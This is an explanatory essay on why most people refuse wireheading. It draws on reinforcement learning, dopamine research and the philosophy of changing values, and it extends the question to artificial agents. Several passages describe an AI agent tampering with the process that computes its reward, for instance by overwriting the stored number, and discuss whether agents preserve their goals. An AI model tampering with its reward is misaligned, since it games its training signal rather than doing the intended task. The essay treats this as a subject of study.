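# Why most people do not wirehead: judging the future by current values, in humans and artificial agents

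## What wireheading is and why most people's refusal needs explaining

Wireheading means triggering a reward signal directly, without the events in the world that normally cause it. With an electrode in the right part of the brain, a person could in principle press a button and get the signal that usually follows a good meal or a friend's praise. Most people say they would refuse such a device. Their refusal needs explaining because people, like other animals, learn from reward. They tend to repeat actions that were followed by reward, and over time their behaviour shifts towards whatever brings more of it. We might therefore expect most people to want the most direct source of reward.

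One explanation is that people judge a possible future by the values they hold now rather than by how satisfied they would be living in it. There are competing explanations. The same question arises for artificial agents, many of which also learn from reward.

The word "wireheading" comes from the science-fiction writer Larry Niven, whose 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy* centres on an addict who feeds electric current into the pleasure centre of the brain. Niven's stories drew on experiments in the 1950s in which James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a lever to stimulate their own brains. Some rats kept pressing until they were exhausted.

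Writers define wireheading more or less broadly. AISafety.info's introductory article *What is wireheading* describes a counter in an agent's head that tracks its satisfaction, and defines wireheading as anything that turns the counter up from inside while the agent's goals in the world stay unmet. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Wireheading* starts with electrodes but also allows the word to cover any method that produces a good feeling without delivering what people value, including cocaine, cigarettes and gambling. The essayist Brian Tomasik (2014) reports a friend's suggestion that whole societies are moving toward wireheading through junk food, video games and birth control.

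On the widest definition, eating dessert is wireheading, so almost everyone does it and there is little refusal to explain. A narrower definition, which covers only acting on the reward system directly, is more useful. An electrode in the brain counts, and a drug that reaches the reward system through the bloodstream comes close. A chocolate bar does not count, because it works through the tongue, as food always has.

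An artificial agent wireheads when it interferes with the process that computes its reward, for instance by overwriting the number in memory. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that people use "wireheading" for several subtly different things in machines, and that the rule producing an agent's reward need not be the agent's goal.

### How learning from reward works

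Suppose a woman who has just moved to a new city walks into a restaurant hungry and eats very well. What happens next illustrates most of the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the theory of learning by reward.

The *reward function* is the rule or mechanism that turns events into reward. Evolution gave her one that rewards eating when she is hungry and penalises burning her tongue. The *reward signal* is the function's output, the quantity that drives learning. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, places the human reward function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he argues that every human desire, including compassion and the desire for justice, comes from it directly or indirectly. If he is right, people's refusal to wirehead is harder to explain, because even the values that lead them to refuse grew out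 of reward.

The *value function* is a learned estimate of how good a situation or plan is. Unlike reward, it looks ahead, estimating the total reward still to come. The side street meant nothing to her before that evening, but now turning into it feels promising, even though she has never been fed at the corner itself.

She improves the estimate by means of the *prediction error*, the gap between what she got and what she expected:

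prediction error = reward received + value of the new situation − value expected

new value = old value + learning rate × prediction error

Suppose she expected a meal worth 4 and got one worth 8, with nothing further to come, and her learning rate is one half. The error is 4, so her estimate rises to 6. On the next visit she gets the same meal, the error is 2, and her estimate rises to 7. On the visit after that, the error is only 1. Eventually she learns nothing more from the food, though it is as good as ever. If the cook then serves a meal worth 6, she is disappointed, although the same meal would have pleased her on the first visit. The middle term in the formula, the value of the new situation, lets learning spread backwards from the food to the smell at the door and from there to the street corner.

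*Credit assignment* is the step that determines which thoughts, actions or situations get strengthened when reward arrives. When someone enjoys a meal at a restaurant, the credit might go to the stew, the cook or the friend who came along. She does not choose which, and the process can get it wrong. If she eats fish and comes down with flu overnight, she may start to dislike fish, even though it didn't make her ill. A restaurant she has never entered gets no credit.

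Dopamine is the best-studied carrier of this signal in the brain. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (Schultz, 2024) reviews the evidence that dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire a short burst when a reward is better than predicted, fall quiet when it is worse, and do not respond when it arrives as predicted. Their signal is therefore closer to "better than expected" than to "good". Monkeys and rodents also repeat actions that trigger artificial excitation of these neurons. With natural rewards, the burst fades as the animal learns to predict the reward, so the animal has to find something better to get the same burst again. Schultz proposes that this is how the brain pushes animals towards the best rewards available. If a device set off the burst on demand, an animal could get it without finding a better reward.

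### Choosing by habit and choosing by plan

*Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2024), a primer, describes two ways a learner can use what it has learned to choose an action. In *model-free* choice, the learner stores a value for each action and takes the action with the highest value. In *model-based* choice, it keeps a map of how situations lead to one another and what each is worth, and uses it to work out an action's consequences before taking it.

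The difference shows when something changes. Suppose a neighbour tells the woman that the cook has left. If she is planning, she goes elsewhere that same evening. If she is deep in conversation and walking out of habit, she may go to the old place anyway. The stored value is a single total with no record of what went into it, so the news can't change it, and it will fall only after a disappointing meal. The map is slower to use and takes more effort, which is why a brain might keep both.

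Researchers can tell the two apart in rats by training them to press a lever for food, making them ill after they eat that food, and then giving them the lever again without any food. After moderate training, rats press much less, as they would if they were picturing the outcome. After extensive training, they keep pressing even though they no longer want the food. A single rat can also switch between the two within seconds. Bernard Balleine and colleagues, whose experiment Drummond and Niv describe, taught hungry rats to press a lever and then pull a chain for food, and tested them when they were full. The rats still pressed the lever but pulled the chain far less often.

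Model-free learning predicts that someone who has never tried a wire will not crave it, because no experience has given the wire credit or a stored value. Tomasik similarly says that simple animals do not know how to fake the reward signal, and that if a drug were common enough in their surroundings, evolution would favour the animals that found it less rewarding. Neither answer fully explains why humans refuse, because humans do know how to fake the signal, and electrodes are much too recent for evolution to have adapted anyone to them.

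People's refusal is hard to explain because they can plan using what they have only heard about. A person can read about the rat experiments and conclude that a wire in the brain would deliver more reward than any restaurant. If people simply chose the future with the most predicted reward, that person should want the wire. People understand the description and still decline, so ignorance can be only part of the explanation. The rest depends on how much they value that future when they imagine it, and why.

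### Reward, pleasure and wanting

In ordinary speech "reward" suggests pleasure, but a signal that drives learning need not feel like anything. Reward in this sense differs from *liking*, the pleasure of having something, and *wanting*, the drive to get it. All three can occur together. A woman enjoys the stew at a restaurant (liking), the meal strengthens her habit of turning down that street (reward), and a week later she feels a pull when she smells the stew from the corner (wanting). But wanting can also continue without liking, and plenty of people feel drawn to a restaurant whose food they stopped enjoying some time ago.

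In the 1980s most neuroscientists believed that dopamine produced pleasure. The psychologist Kent Berridge believed it too, but recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that experiments on rats changed his mind. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes the evidence. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so experimenters can gauge liking without asking the animal to work for anything. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain never ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord, yet they reacted normally when experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths. When experimenters stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued and ate more food without appearing to like it more. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes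 dopamine, also give normal ratings to the taste of milkshakes.

The experiments on liking are hard to reconcile with the older view that dopamine is the source of pleasure, and Robinson and Berridge report that most researchers on emotion no longer hold that view. Schultz still suggests that the dopamine neuron may be a version of the "Hedonistic Neuron", an earlier theorist's idea of a cell that maximises its own activity as a local stand-in for pleasure.

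People can even want something without noticing that they want it. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge recount, cocaine users chose between a button that delivered salt water and one that delivered a dose of cocaine too small to feel. The users said that both were placebo, and often insisted that they had sampled the two equally. But they had pressed the cocaine button more, without any pleasure or desire that they could report.

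A wire that worked on dopamine alone might keep someone pressing the button without much enjoyment, and it is easy to explain why someone would refuse it. The Alignment Forum entry says that most imagined forms of wireheading may be like this, but adds that there seems to be no reason why a different wire could not produce real pleasure. Refusing a wire that produced real pleasure is much harder to explain, at least for anyone who accepts psychological hedonism, the theory that people ultimately do everything for their own pleasure or relief from pain.

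### What "people do not wirehead" claims

The phrase covers at least three separate claims:

- People who have never tried wireheading do not seek it out.
- People would refuse it if someone offered it to them.
- People who had tried it could stop.

Any of these could be true while another is false. Any learner with no experience of the wire would probably not seek it, so the fact that people don't seek it reveals little about what they value. Refusing it is a considered judgement about a described future, and bears most directly on the idea that people judge by their present values. Whether they could stop depends on what the experience does to wanting and to the stored values behind habit. Someone could refuse the wire for excellent reasons and still be unable to stop using it if a surgeon fitted it anyway, since, as Robinson and Berridge stress, strong urges to take a drug often persist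 in people who sincerely want to quit.

Almost nobody has ever been offered a safe, cheap device, so the evidence is indirect. Schultz notes that no one has tested humans for self-stimulation of dopamine neurons. Only a few patients have controlled electrodes in their own brains, and they were ill. Animals have had much freer access to stimulation, but a rat cannot decide in advance from a description of the device, so its behaviour is better evidence about stopping after starting than about refusing to start.

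Drug use is the closest thing to a large-scale test of whether people would wirehead. Very large numbers of people have had the chance to try drugs, but the danger, the price and the law give them reasons to abstain that would not apply to a safe wire. Researchers have also used surveys to put the choice to people directly, offering either a pill or the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that would give its user the illusion of any life they liked. People's answers about an imaginary machine may not match what they would do with a real one. Psychologists have approached the question indirectly, by testing how much a person's present state, such as hunger, affects their forecast of what they will want later.

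Researchers can work out in theory what an artificial agent of a given design would do if it could alter its own reward. With trained systems, they can also test this by giving an agent access to the process that computes its reward and observing what it does.

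## The argument that people judge a future by the values they hold now

The idea that people turn down the wire because they judge it by their present values can be written out as an argument:

1. When people choose by planning, they picture the futures open to them and pick the one they rate highest.
2. They rate each future by their current values, meaning what they care about at the moment of choosing, even when they know that the choice will change those values.
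3. Most people currently care a great deal about things other than how they feel, such as their children, their work and whether their beliefs are true.
4. Life on the wire would go so badly for those things that the pleasure would not make up for it.
5. So most people rate life on the wire below the life they have, and refuse it.

Few would dispute premises 3 and 4 for a wire that kept its user in a chair all day. Premise 2 is more contentious. According to it, most people do not rate a future simply as the person living in it would. Someone could choose that way if all she cared about now was how satisfied she will be later. The premise is therefore not a truism, though it can look like one because nobody can choose with values she doesn't have yet.

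The premise is about how people choose. Philosophers have mostly asked how people should choose when they know their values will change, and that question could have a different answer.

### Two rules for scoring a future

*L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014), a post on a philosophy blog, sets out the problem in a bare form. Someone prefers one option now but knows that in two hours she will rank the options the other way round. Which ranking should she use? In some cases it seems right to use the present one, and in others the later one. Each ranking corresponds to a rule:

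- *The current-values rule:* score each future by the weights you give things now.
- *The later-values rule:* score each future by the weights you would give things while living in it.

Suppose that Ruth has two children and a job she likes. Her children get half the weight in her decisions, her work gets 0.3 and feeling good gets 0.2. On a scale from 0 to 10, her ordinary life scores 8 for the children, 6 for work and 5 for how she feels. On the wire she would feel as good as anyone can, which is a 10, but she would neglect everything else, so the children and the work would both score 0. By her current values:

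ordinary life = (0.5 × 8) + (0.3 × 6) + (0.2 × 5) = 6.8

wire = (0.5 × 0) + (0.3 × 0) + (0.2 × 10) = 2.0

Ruth refuses, and it isn't close. The same two futures come out differently under other weights:

| Whose weights | Children, work, feeling good | Ordinary life | Wire | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth now | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 6.8 | 2.0 | Refuse |
| Ruth after a month on the wire | 0, 0, 1 | 5.0 | 10.0 | Accept |
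| Someone who cares mostly about feeling good | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 5.4 | 8.0 | Accept |

If Ruth chose by the values she would have on the wire, she would accept it. But the last person in the table also accepts, even though he uses the current-values rule. The rule alone therefore doesn't rule out wireheading, and what a person values matters just as much. Under the current-values rule, if the ratio between the weights Ruth gives her children and her work stays the same, she refuses as long as feeling good has less than about 59 per cent of the total weight.

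Her answer also depends on the zeros for her children and her work. If the wire ran for only an hour each evening, lifted her mood to a 10 and affected nothing else, her children would still score 8 and her work 6. Life with the wire would then score 7.8, compared with 6.8 for ordinary life. By her current values, Ruth should accept it unless she suspects that an hour would soon turn into the whole night.

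The table needs one correction. Under the later-values rule, Ruth should score ordinary life by the values she would keep if she stayed in it, which gives 6.8 rather than 5. The wire still scores higher, but the two comparisons are different. Richard Pettigrew (2018) illustrates the difference in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book on how to decide when one's values may change. He describes a woman called Deborah, who wants a baby and is carrying a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. But if she conceives now, she will come to love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait. Pettigrew argues that this gladness is no reason to go ahead, because she would be judging both lives by values she would hold in only one of them. She should instead compare how much she would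 value each life if she were living it.

A wired Ruth would be glad of the wire too, whatever she had given up for it. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein have a similar worry about nudges, which are small interventions that steer people's choices. In a later paper, Pettigrew reports their concern that a person may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it led her into an experience that changed her values.

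### Evaluating before the change or after it

Tomasik makes much the same argument by asking when an agent evaluates its actions. If it rates each action by the values it has before acting, tampering with those values would look like a bad idea, because the agent would then stop working for the things it now wants. An agent that uses the values it has afterwards can cheat by rewriting itself to give the action it has just taken the highest possible score. Tomasik was thinking mainly of software. He calls the argument speculative and says that experience with real AI systems may prove it wrong.

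For people, he adapts Nozick's experience machine so that its users would believe that they, their families and the whole world were perfectly happy. He models what a person wants as a weighted sum of people's happiness. In one illustration, a woman gives her own happiness a weight of 1, that of her two children and her brother 0.5 each, her spouse's 0.3 and her best friend's 0.1. The other people's weights add up to 1.9, almost twice her own. The machine would greatly increase her happiness but nobody else's, so she stays out. If someone put her in anyway, she wouldn't mind, because she would believe that all was well.

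Tomasik's machine changes its user's beliefs. She still cares about her family but is wrong about how they are doing, whereas Ruth on the wire might know exactly how her children were and no longer care. Both futures are bad by the values each woman has beforehand, because in both the children have lost their mother.

In a well-known thought experiment that does not involve pleasure, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He knows that if he takes it, he will become a murderer and have no regrets. He refuses because he does not want anyone to die, and taking the pill would lead to deaths. It would be very strange for him to accept on the grounds that his future self will have no complaints. In Scott Alexander's version, in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, he refuses even when the offer comes with a million dollars.

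The Gandhi case makes the current-values rule look natural, but it is an imperfect comparison with wireheading. Gandhi has a moral reason to refuse, since other people would die, while someone without dependants might have no such reason to refuse the wire. The case is also hypothetical, so it shows what we expect a committed pacifist to do, which may differ from what people do when an offer is real.

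Alexander then changes the pill so that each dose makes Gandhi only 1 per cent less reluctant to murder, again for a million dollars. One dose seems harmless, and he could give the money to charity. Suppose that he is comfortable with becoming 5 per cent less pacifist, but no more, so he takes five pills. When he considers a sixth, his values have already changed slightly, and he is now comfortable with another 5 per cent. This repeats until he is murdering people. Judging by current values protects a person from a large, sudden change, but much less well from a series of small ones. Ruth might come to accept a wire in the same way if someone turned it up a little each month.

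If Gandhi foresees the whole sequence, he has reason, judging by his original values, to commit to a limit before he takes the first pill. Alexander suggests that he hand his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes more than five pills.

Current values can also keep a person in a bad condition. In *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness*, erratio (2010) applied the pill thought experiment to psychiatry, arguing that someone whose values have been shaped by an illness may refuse a cure because of those values. A commenter replied that this depends on what else he cares about. A depressed man who values not being deluded might still take the pill because his depression hurts his family.

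### Whether the argument is empty

We can always say that a person chose what she valued more, which was pleasure if she accepted the wire and something else if she refused it. If the argument fits either choice, it doesn't explain why she made the one she did.

The objection succeeds against anyone who infers people's values from their choices alone. Pettigrew's account of temptation gives a good reason not to do this. Economists often treat temptation as a temporary change in preferences, so that a person who reaches for one more chocolate briefly values pleasure above health. Pettigrew points out that temptation feels like a struggle, and someone whose values had simply switched would have nothing to struggle with. He proposes that the person still values health more, but an urge interferes with the way her values usually guide her actions. If that is right, people can act against their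 values, and there are facts about what they value that their behaviour doesn't settle.

A researcher could therefore test the argument by first finding out what people care about, from what they say, how they spend their time and what they make sacrifices for, and then offering them the wire. If the argument is right, people who put more weight on feeling good should accept more often. People in general should accept more often when the wire would leave their family and work unharmed. Assuring people that they would be thrilled with it afterwards should do little to persuade those who don't care much about being thrilled.

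The argument explains little when someone accounts for a case that doesn't fit by adding a new value after the fact, such as a love of authenticity that nobody had noticed before. It also assumes premise 3 without explaining how learning from reward could leave people caring about anything besides reward. Byrnes and another AI safety researcher, Alex Turner, have each tried to explain this.

### The hedonist's reply

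Some psychological hedonists hold that people pursue the largest total of future pleasure. If they are right, anyone who believes the wire works would accept it, so informed refusals are direct evidence against their view.

A hedonist can reply that people may choose whichever option is most pleasant to think about now. The thought of sitting blissfully in a chair while one's children go hungry is horrible, so people refuse and the thought goes away. On this view, Ruth is still acting for the sake of her own feelings, but they are the ones she has while deciding.

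In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, describes a choice that seems to count against this reply. He says that he would not put himself into a holodeck, a completely convincing simulated world, even if he could take a pill to forget that it was simulated. If he only wanted to be rid of an unpleasant thought, the pill would be enough. The hedonist can correctly answer that entering the holodeck and then forgetting is itself unpleasant to think about, and that Yudkowsky has to think about it before he can take the pill. The hedonist's position is hard to refute by pointing to choices, because every choice comes with some feeling about the options.

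But the position has become much less hedonistic. Ruth finds the thought of the wire horrible because she loves her children, and someone who did not care about them could picture the same scene calmly. So the hedonist now explains her refusal by her current values, and adds that she registers them as pleasant and unpleasant feelings. The brain may well work that way, but it doesn't follow that she is pursuing those feelings. If she were, she would be giving up decades of bliss to avoid a few seconds of discomfort, which is a terrible choice for anyone whose only goal is pleasure.

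### Whether prudence requires weight for later values

Ignoring what one will want later can seem imprudent. Pettigrew imagines a man called Erik whose pension scheme offers him a free trip to a theme park full of frightening rides when he is ninety, if he pays in an extra £50 this month. Erik loves such rides now and probably won't at ninety, but he would pay if he went by his current tastes alone.

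A defender of the current-values rule can reply that Erik wants to enjoy himself, and a terrified ninety-year-old on a roller coaster is not enjoying himself. Erik wants to go on rides only if he still wants to when the day comes. Many desires don't have this condition. Derek Parfit, whom Pettigrew quotes, wrote that when he was young he most wanted to be a poet, and that this desire did not depend on his continuing to have it. Ruth likewise wants her children to be well looked after even in a future where she has stopped caring.

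Other cases are harder to settle this way. Pettigrew spent more than a decade unable to decide whether to adopt a child. He valued his time with friends, and he had watched some of them become parents and come to value time with their child more. If he adopted, he might be happy with a life he did not currently want. Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that the reasons a person will have later already give her reasons now. On that view, Pettigrew should give some weight to the values he would have as a parent.

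Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group made up of past, present and future selves, with the present self making decisions on the group's behalf. His essay for the blog Open for Debate (2021) describes the result as something like a moral duty. The present self must give future selves some weight, since its decisions affect them, but it may give itself a bit more. Formally, the value of an outcome is a weighted average:

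value = (weight of self 1 × value to self 1) + (weight of self 2 × value to self 2) + …

where the weights add up to 1.

For Ruth, the wire is worth 2.0 by her present values and 10 by the values she would have on it, while ordinary life is worth 6.8 throughout. If *w* is the weight she gives to her wired self, the wire is worth 2.0 × (1 − *w*) + 10 × *w*. This exceeds 6.8 only when *w* is greater than 0.6. So a prudent Ruth can give her later values quite a lot of weight and still refuse. (The calculation assumes that a 10 for one self means the same as a 10 for another, which some philosophers deny.)

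Ruth's wired self could deserve more than 60 per cent of the vote if each year of her life counts as one self with an equal vote. Suppose she is thirty and expects to live to eighty. Her wired selves then have fifty of the eighty votes, or 62.5 per cent, so she should take the wire. If she were forty, they would have only half the votes, and she should refuse.

Pettigrew rejects giving past, present and future selves equal weight. Suppose a woman in an oppressive society has one of each. She can campaign for reform, which would give her a life that all three selves rate at 4. Or she can leave society as it is, which her past and present selves rate at 2, and train herself to approve of it, so that her future self rates it at 9. With equal weights, learning to approve averages 4.3 and reform averages 4, so she should learn to approve of her oppression. He calls such conclusions monstrous in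 some cases. In milder cases, they describe a person who has sold out. Ruth would make the same trade by choosing the wire, because nothing she cares about would get better apart from her mood, and she would become someone who is satisfied with that.

So Pettigrew proposes giving more weight to selves whose values are close to one's present values. He supports this with Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman, a socialist who is due to inherit large estates and signs a document that will give them to the peasants. Only his wife can cancel the document, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to. Years later, having lost his ideals, he asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks that she should still refuse. Normally the person who received a promise can release the other from it, so it seems that the older man is, in some sense that matters, no longer the person she promised. The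 wired Ruth shares hardly any values with the present Ruth, so if closeness of values determines weight, her weight should be far below 0.6.

A critic could object that this lets the present self decide which future selves count, and so assumes much of what the current-values rule was supposed to justify. The years of bliss would, after all, be Ruth's own. I think this objection weakens the claim that refusing is the only rational choice more than it weakens the explanation of why people refuse, since people may favour their present values whether or not they are justified in doing so.

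*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that it is not irrational to let one's goals go. The paper is about superintelligent AI, but its argument covers any rational agent. Suppose that Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it, and the wall stays half painted. According to the paper, she worked towards the goal while she had it, and after she lost it she didn't fail at anything she was trying to do. A critic replied in the paper's online discussion that Marian went wrong when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and knew that she was giving it up. One of the paper's authors answered that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it, and that the paper denies only that dropping it is irrational.

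People refuse to wirehead because they have practical reasons to keep their current values, and this explanation is enough even if logic doesn't require them to. A person who wants her children looked after, for example, has a reason to keep caring about them. Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that even when an agent's basic desires are picked at random, choosing rationally biases it towards preserving them.

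Another participant in the same discussion wrote the two rules as sums over time. One agent maximises the total of V₀(sₜ), where sₜ is the state of the world at time *t* and V₀ is how the agent values things at the start. The other maximises the total of Vₜ(sₜ), where Vₜ is how it values things at time *t*. The participant noted that the second agent would want to switch at once to goals that are very easy to achieve. This is wireheading, so people who consistently followed the second rule would seek it out.

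Still, premise 2 is probably too strong. People become parents or emigrate knowing that it may change them. Some of them already want to be changed. Pettigrew describes a man, Giang, who values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued frivolity a little more, and who could get his wish by spending time with a less serious friend. Others seem to give their later values some weight in their own right. A safer premise is that people give most of the weight to their current values, especially when the later ones are very different. That is enough to explain why they refuse to wirehead, and it is consistent with deciding to have a child.

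### Other explanations of the refusal

People might refuse to wirehead for reasons that have little to do with how they judge possible futures. If people pursue future pleasure, as some hedonists believe, at least one of these reasons must explain why they refuse.

The most obvious reasons to refuse wireheading are that brain surgery can go wrong, electrodes are expensive, and friends might disapprove. These are also reasons under a person's current values, but they are objections to a particular device, and a better device would remove them.

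A person may also lack first-hand experience of wireheading. She can't have formed a habit of doing something she has never tried, and when she plans, she may be unable to imagine how good it would feel.

A person who refuses to wirehead may simply prefer the status quo. People often stick with what they have because they have it. Someone with this preference would refuse to go on the wire and, if she were already on it, would refuse to come off.

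Finally, evolution may have built in safeguards, and Tomasik suggests that boredom is one. An animal that never tired of a reward might keep seeking it from one source until it died of exhaustion or thirst. Each extra portion of food also does less for an animal's chances of reproducing, so evolution should make it less rewarding. Another safeguard he describes, against pleasant delusions, is that people can't believe something by willpower, because the parts of the brain that handle deliberate control can't directly change beliefs. Neither safeguard would necessarily work against an electrode, which might bypass boredom and requires no false belief.

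The explanations lead to different expectations about what people would do if the circumstances changed:

| Explanation | If the wire were safe, free and respectable | If they had already tried it | If it were already in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current values | Refuse, if it would displace what they care about | Refuse again if their values survived the trial, continue if not | Remove it if they still care about what it displaces, keep it if not |
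| Danger, cost and stigma | Accept | Continue | Keep it |
| No first-hand experience | Feel no pull towards it | Want more | Keep it |
| Preference for the status quo | Refuse | Go back to ordinary life after a short trial | Keep it |
| Boredom | Try it | Lose interest | Stop using it |

Several of these explanations could be true of the same person. The evolutionary explanation, for example, is compatible with the argument from current values. Tomasik asked the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber whether AIs were likely to wirehead, and Schmidhuber replied that the ones that didn't would be the ones to survive. In humans, selection could have made parents care about their children and therefore refuse to wirehead. Evolution would then explain where people's values came from, and the current-values rule would describe how people use them.

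Offering a safe wire to people who have never tried one would be the best way to test whether they refuse because of their current values rather than because of danger, cost or stigma. Their choices after a trial would be harder to interpret. If they want to continue, the trial may have shown them what they were missing, or it may have changed what they care about, and an observer would see the same behavior in both cases.

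Whether someone would have a wire removed can show if they are judging by their current values or just prefer the status quo, but only if the wire hasn't changed their values. Suppose Ruth learns that a surgeon fitted her with a wire last week and that it has been keeping her from her children, whom she still loves. If she wants it out, she isn't showing a preference for the status quo. Suppose instead that she has had the wire for ten years and no longer cares about her children. By her current values she should now keep it, so her contentment would be no evidence against the argument. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for people to decide what to do by what they wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew disagrees, at least where an earlier self made sacrifices that benefit the present one. If Ruth had saved for a comfortable old age before she got the wire, her earlier self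 might have a claim of that kind on her later self, though it is hard to see what would motivate her later self to honour it.

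## How learning from reward can produce values that are not about reward

Ruth refuses the wire because she cares about her children and her work. If reward shaped everything she cares about, as Byrnes believes, why did she end up loving her children rather than the reward that came with them? Byrnes and Turner give similar answers. Reward strengthens whatever a person was thinking and doing around the time it arrived, and people are rarely thinking about reward.

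### Where the credit goes

Turner's example is an evening out. Someone takes a bite of pizza, the taste sets off reward in the brain, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led up to the bite. These might include:

- that it would be fun to see friends
- that the pizza place is close by
- that someone who has just ordered at a till should get out a wallet
- that a slice near the mouth is ready to bite

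Each of these thoughts becomes more likely the next time a similar situation comes up. After enough evenings like this, the person is keener on pizza and on seeing friends, but no keener on reward itself, which didn't feature in any of the thoughts. Turner thinks people come to care about dogs through the same kind of learning.

If the person had been thinking "this will really set off my reward circuitry", that thought would have shared the credit with thoughts about the friends and the pizza place. Someone who often decided things that way would come to care about reward for its own sake, and Turner accepts that this could end in wireheading. But reward can strengthen the thought only if it occurs and influences the decision.

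Thoughts about reward also come late in life. Byrnes points out that people can like or dislike only what they have a concept of, and a child has a concept of sweets years before she has one of neural signals. By then it may be too late for the signals to get much credit, because of an effect called blocking. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, describe its discovery by the psychologist Leon Kamin. Once a rat has fully learned that one cue predicts an outcome, it learns nothing about a second cue that the experimenter adds alongside the first. The outcome is no longer a surprise, so there is no prediction error to learn from. If sweets deliver a reward of 10 and the thought of sweets already has a value of 10, then adding the thought "certain signals in my brain", with a value of 0, gives:

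prediction error = 10 − (10 + 0) = 0

Byrnes calls this "Finders Keepers" in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He adds that credit may go mainly to things that come slightly before the reward. If so, the reward signal itself comes too late to get much credit.

Byrnes suggests that, as a first approximation, whatever thought is active gets the credit. Built-in biases also affect what gets credit. Rats readily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before a shock and to feel sick at a taste that comes before vomiting, but they don't readily link the sound to vomiting or the taste to a shock. People can credit the wrong thing even when they are told what matters. In the first of four experiments in *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (2026), 504 people chose between coloured options to win coins. The experimenters told them to go by colour and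 ignore whether an option was on the left or the right, which was random. They still learned values for left and right.

### From means to ends

Something that starts as a means can come to be wanted for itself, which is one reply to a sceptic who says that friends and pizza are still only means to reward. Byrnes gives an example from when he first had a smartphone. At first he took it out of his pocket to check Twitter, but after a while he was taking it out without knowing why, because the action had become appealing in itself.

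Experiments on rats provide better evidence. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) reviews how animals and people acquire new ends, meaning things they seek for their own sake. In one study, Parkinson and colleagues repeatedly showed rats a visual cue and then gave them sugar water. Next they made the sugar water unappealing by pairing it with a chemical that causes sickness. Finally they gave the rats a lever that produced only the cue, and the rats pressed it. If the rats had valued the cue only as a sign that sugar water was coming, they should have stopped caring about it once they stopped wanting the sugar water.

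In another experiment, Rescorla paired a light with food, then paired a tone with the light without giving any more food. After he made the food less desirable, the animals stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone. The tone's value no longer seemed to depend on the food.

Learning can assign credit to something in the outside world even when an experimenter triggers the reward signal directly. In the mouse study *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025), researchers stimulated dopamine neurons while presenting a cue, and the mice then worked to get the cue.

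Wanting to see a light is still very different from loving a dog. Acquired ends also tend to weaken when the original reward stops, at least in the place where it stopped. Rigoli suggests that people might build abstract values out of concrete ones. Someone who has won approval for attending services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to their parents might come to value tradition as such. He says this is speculation. So there is good evidence that learning from reward can create new ends in animals, but it is only a conjecture that it created people's concern for justice or their children.

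### Why the learned values oppose the wire

Turner applies this to wireheading. A woman who has come to care about dogs can foresee that the wire would make her care about the wire and neglect her dogs. Her present values therefore give her a reason to avoid that change, even though reward produced those values.

Turner argues that a process that favours reward need not eventually produce creatures that seek it. Evolution favoured leaving descendants, yet it did not produce people whose overriding aim is to leave as many as possible. A process that selects for reward also selects for whatever reliably accompanies it, such as eating or having friends, and a creature could end up caring about any of these.

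He concedes that many people care somewhat about pleasure for its own sake, and that some care about it a lot. He expects that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the enjoyment of a pizza without the pizza over eating one without enjoying it. If they cared only about having eaten pizza, they would choose the pizza. The explanation therefore depends on how much people care about pleasure relative to other things, as in Ruth's case.

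### Judging plans by the value function as it stands

Turner's argument is mainly about learners that repeat what worked. Byrnes extends it to planning, and we need that extension to explain why someone turns down a wire she has only read about. In his account, a person thinks of a plan and pictures what would probably follow. Her current value function, shaped by past experience, makes the picture appealing or unappealing, and she goes ahead or drops the idea. She does not need to work out how much reward the plan would bring. Even if she knew that it would bring far more than her value function predicts, this knowledge would not automatically correct the value function.

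Byrnes illustrates this with cocaine, which he has never taken. He is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, but he feels more or less indifferent when he imagines taking it. He has read neuroscience papers on how the drug works without developing a craving, and he observes that people become addicted by taking cocaine rather than by reading about it.

In his earlier essay, he describes a person as an agent with desires plus a small, stupid demon that edits those desires. The demon stands for credit assignment, and it adjusts a desire whenever there is a prediction error. The agent and demon together move towards reward over time, but the agent acts on her current desires. When she is deciding whether to try cocaine for the first time, the demon has not yet edited her desires to make her want it.

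She may also have opinions about what the demon does. Byrnes would not mind gradually coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if he gradually stopped loving his children.

He distinguishes two drives:

- A *weak wireheading drive* is a desire for more reward, other things being equal.
- A *strong wireheading drive* is a desire for more reward at any cost.

Byrnes treats the desire for reward as roughly the desire to feel good, and he thinks almost everyone has the weak drive but almost nobody has the strong one. The weak drive is hard to avoid because sooner or later a person will be thinking about how good something feels just as their brain assigns credit. He argues that the strong drive is easy to avoid, since the brain only has to assign credit to something else once.

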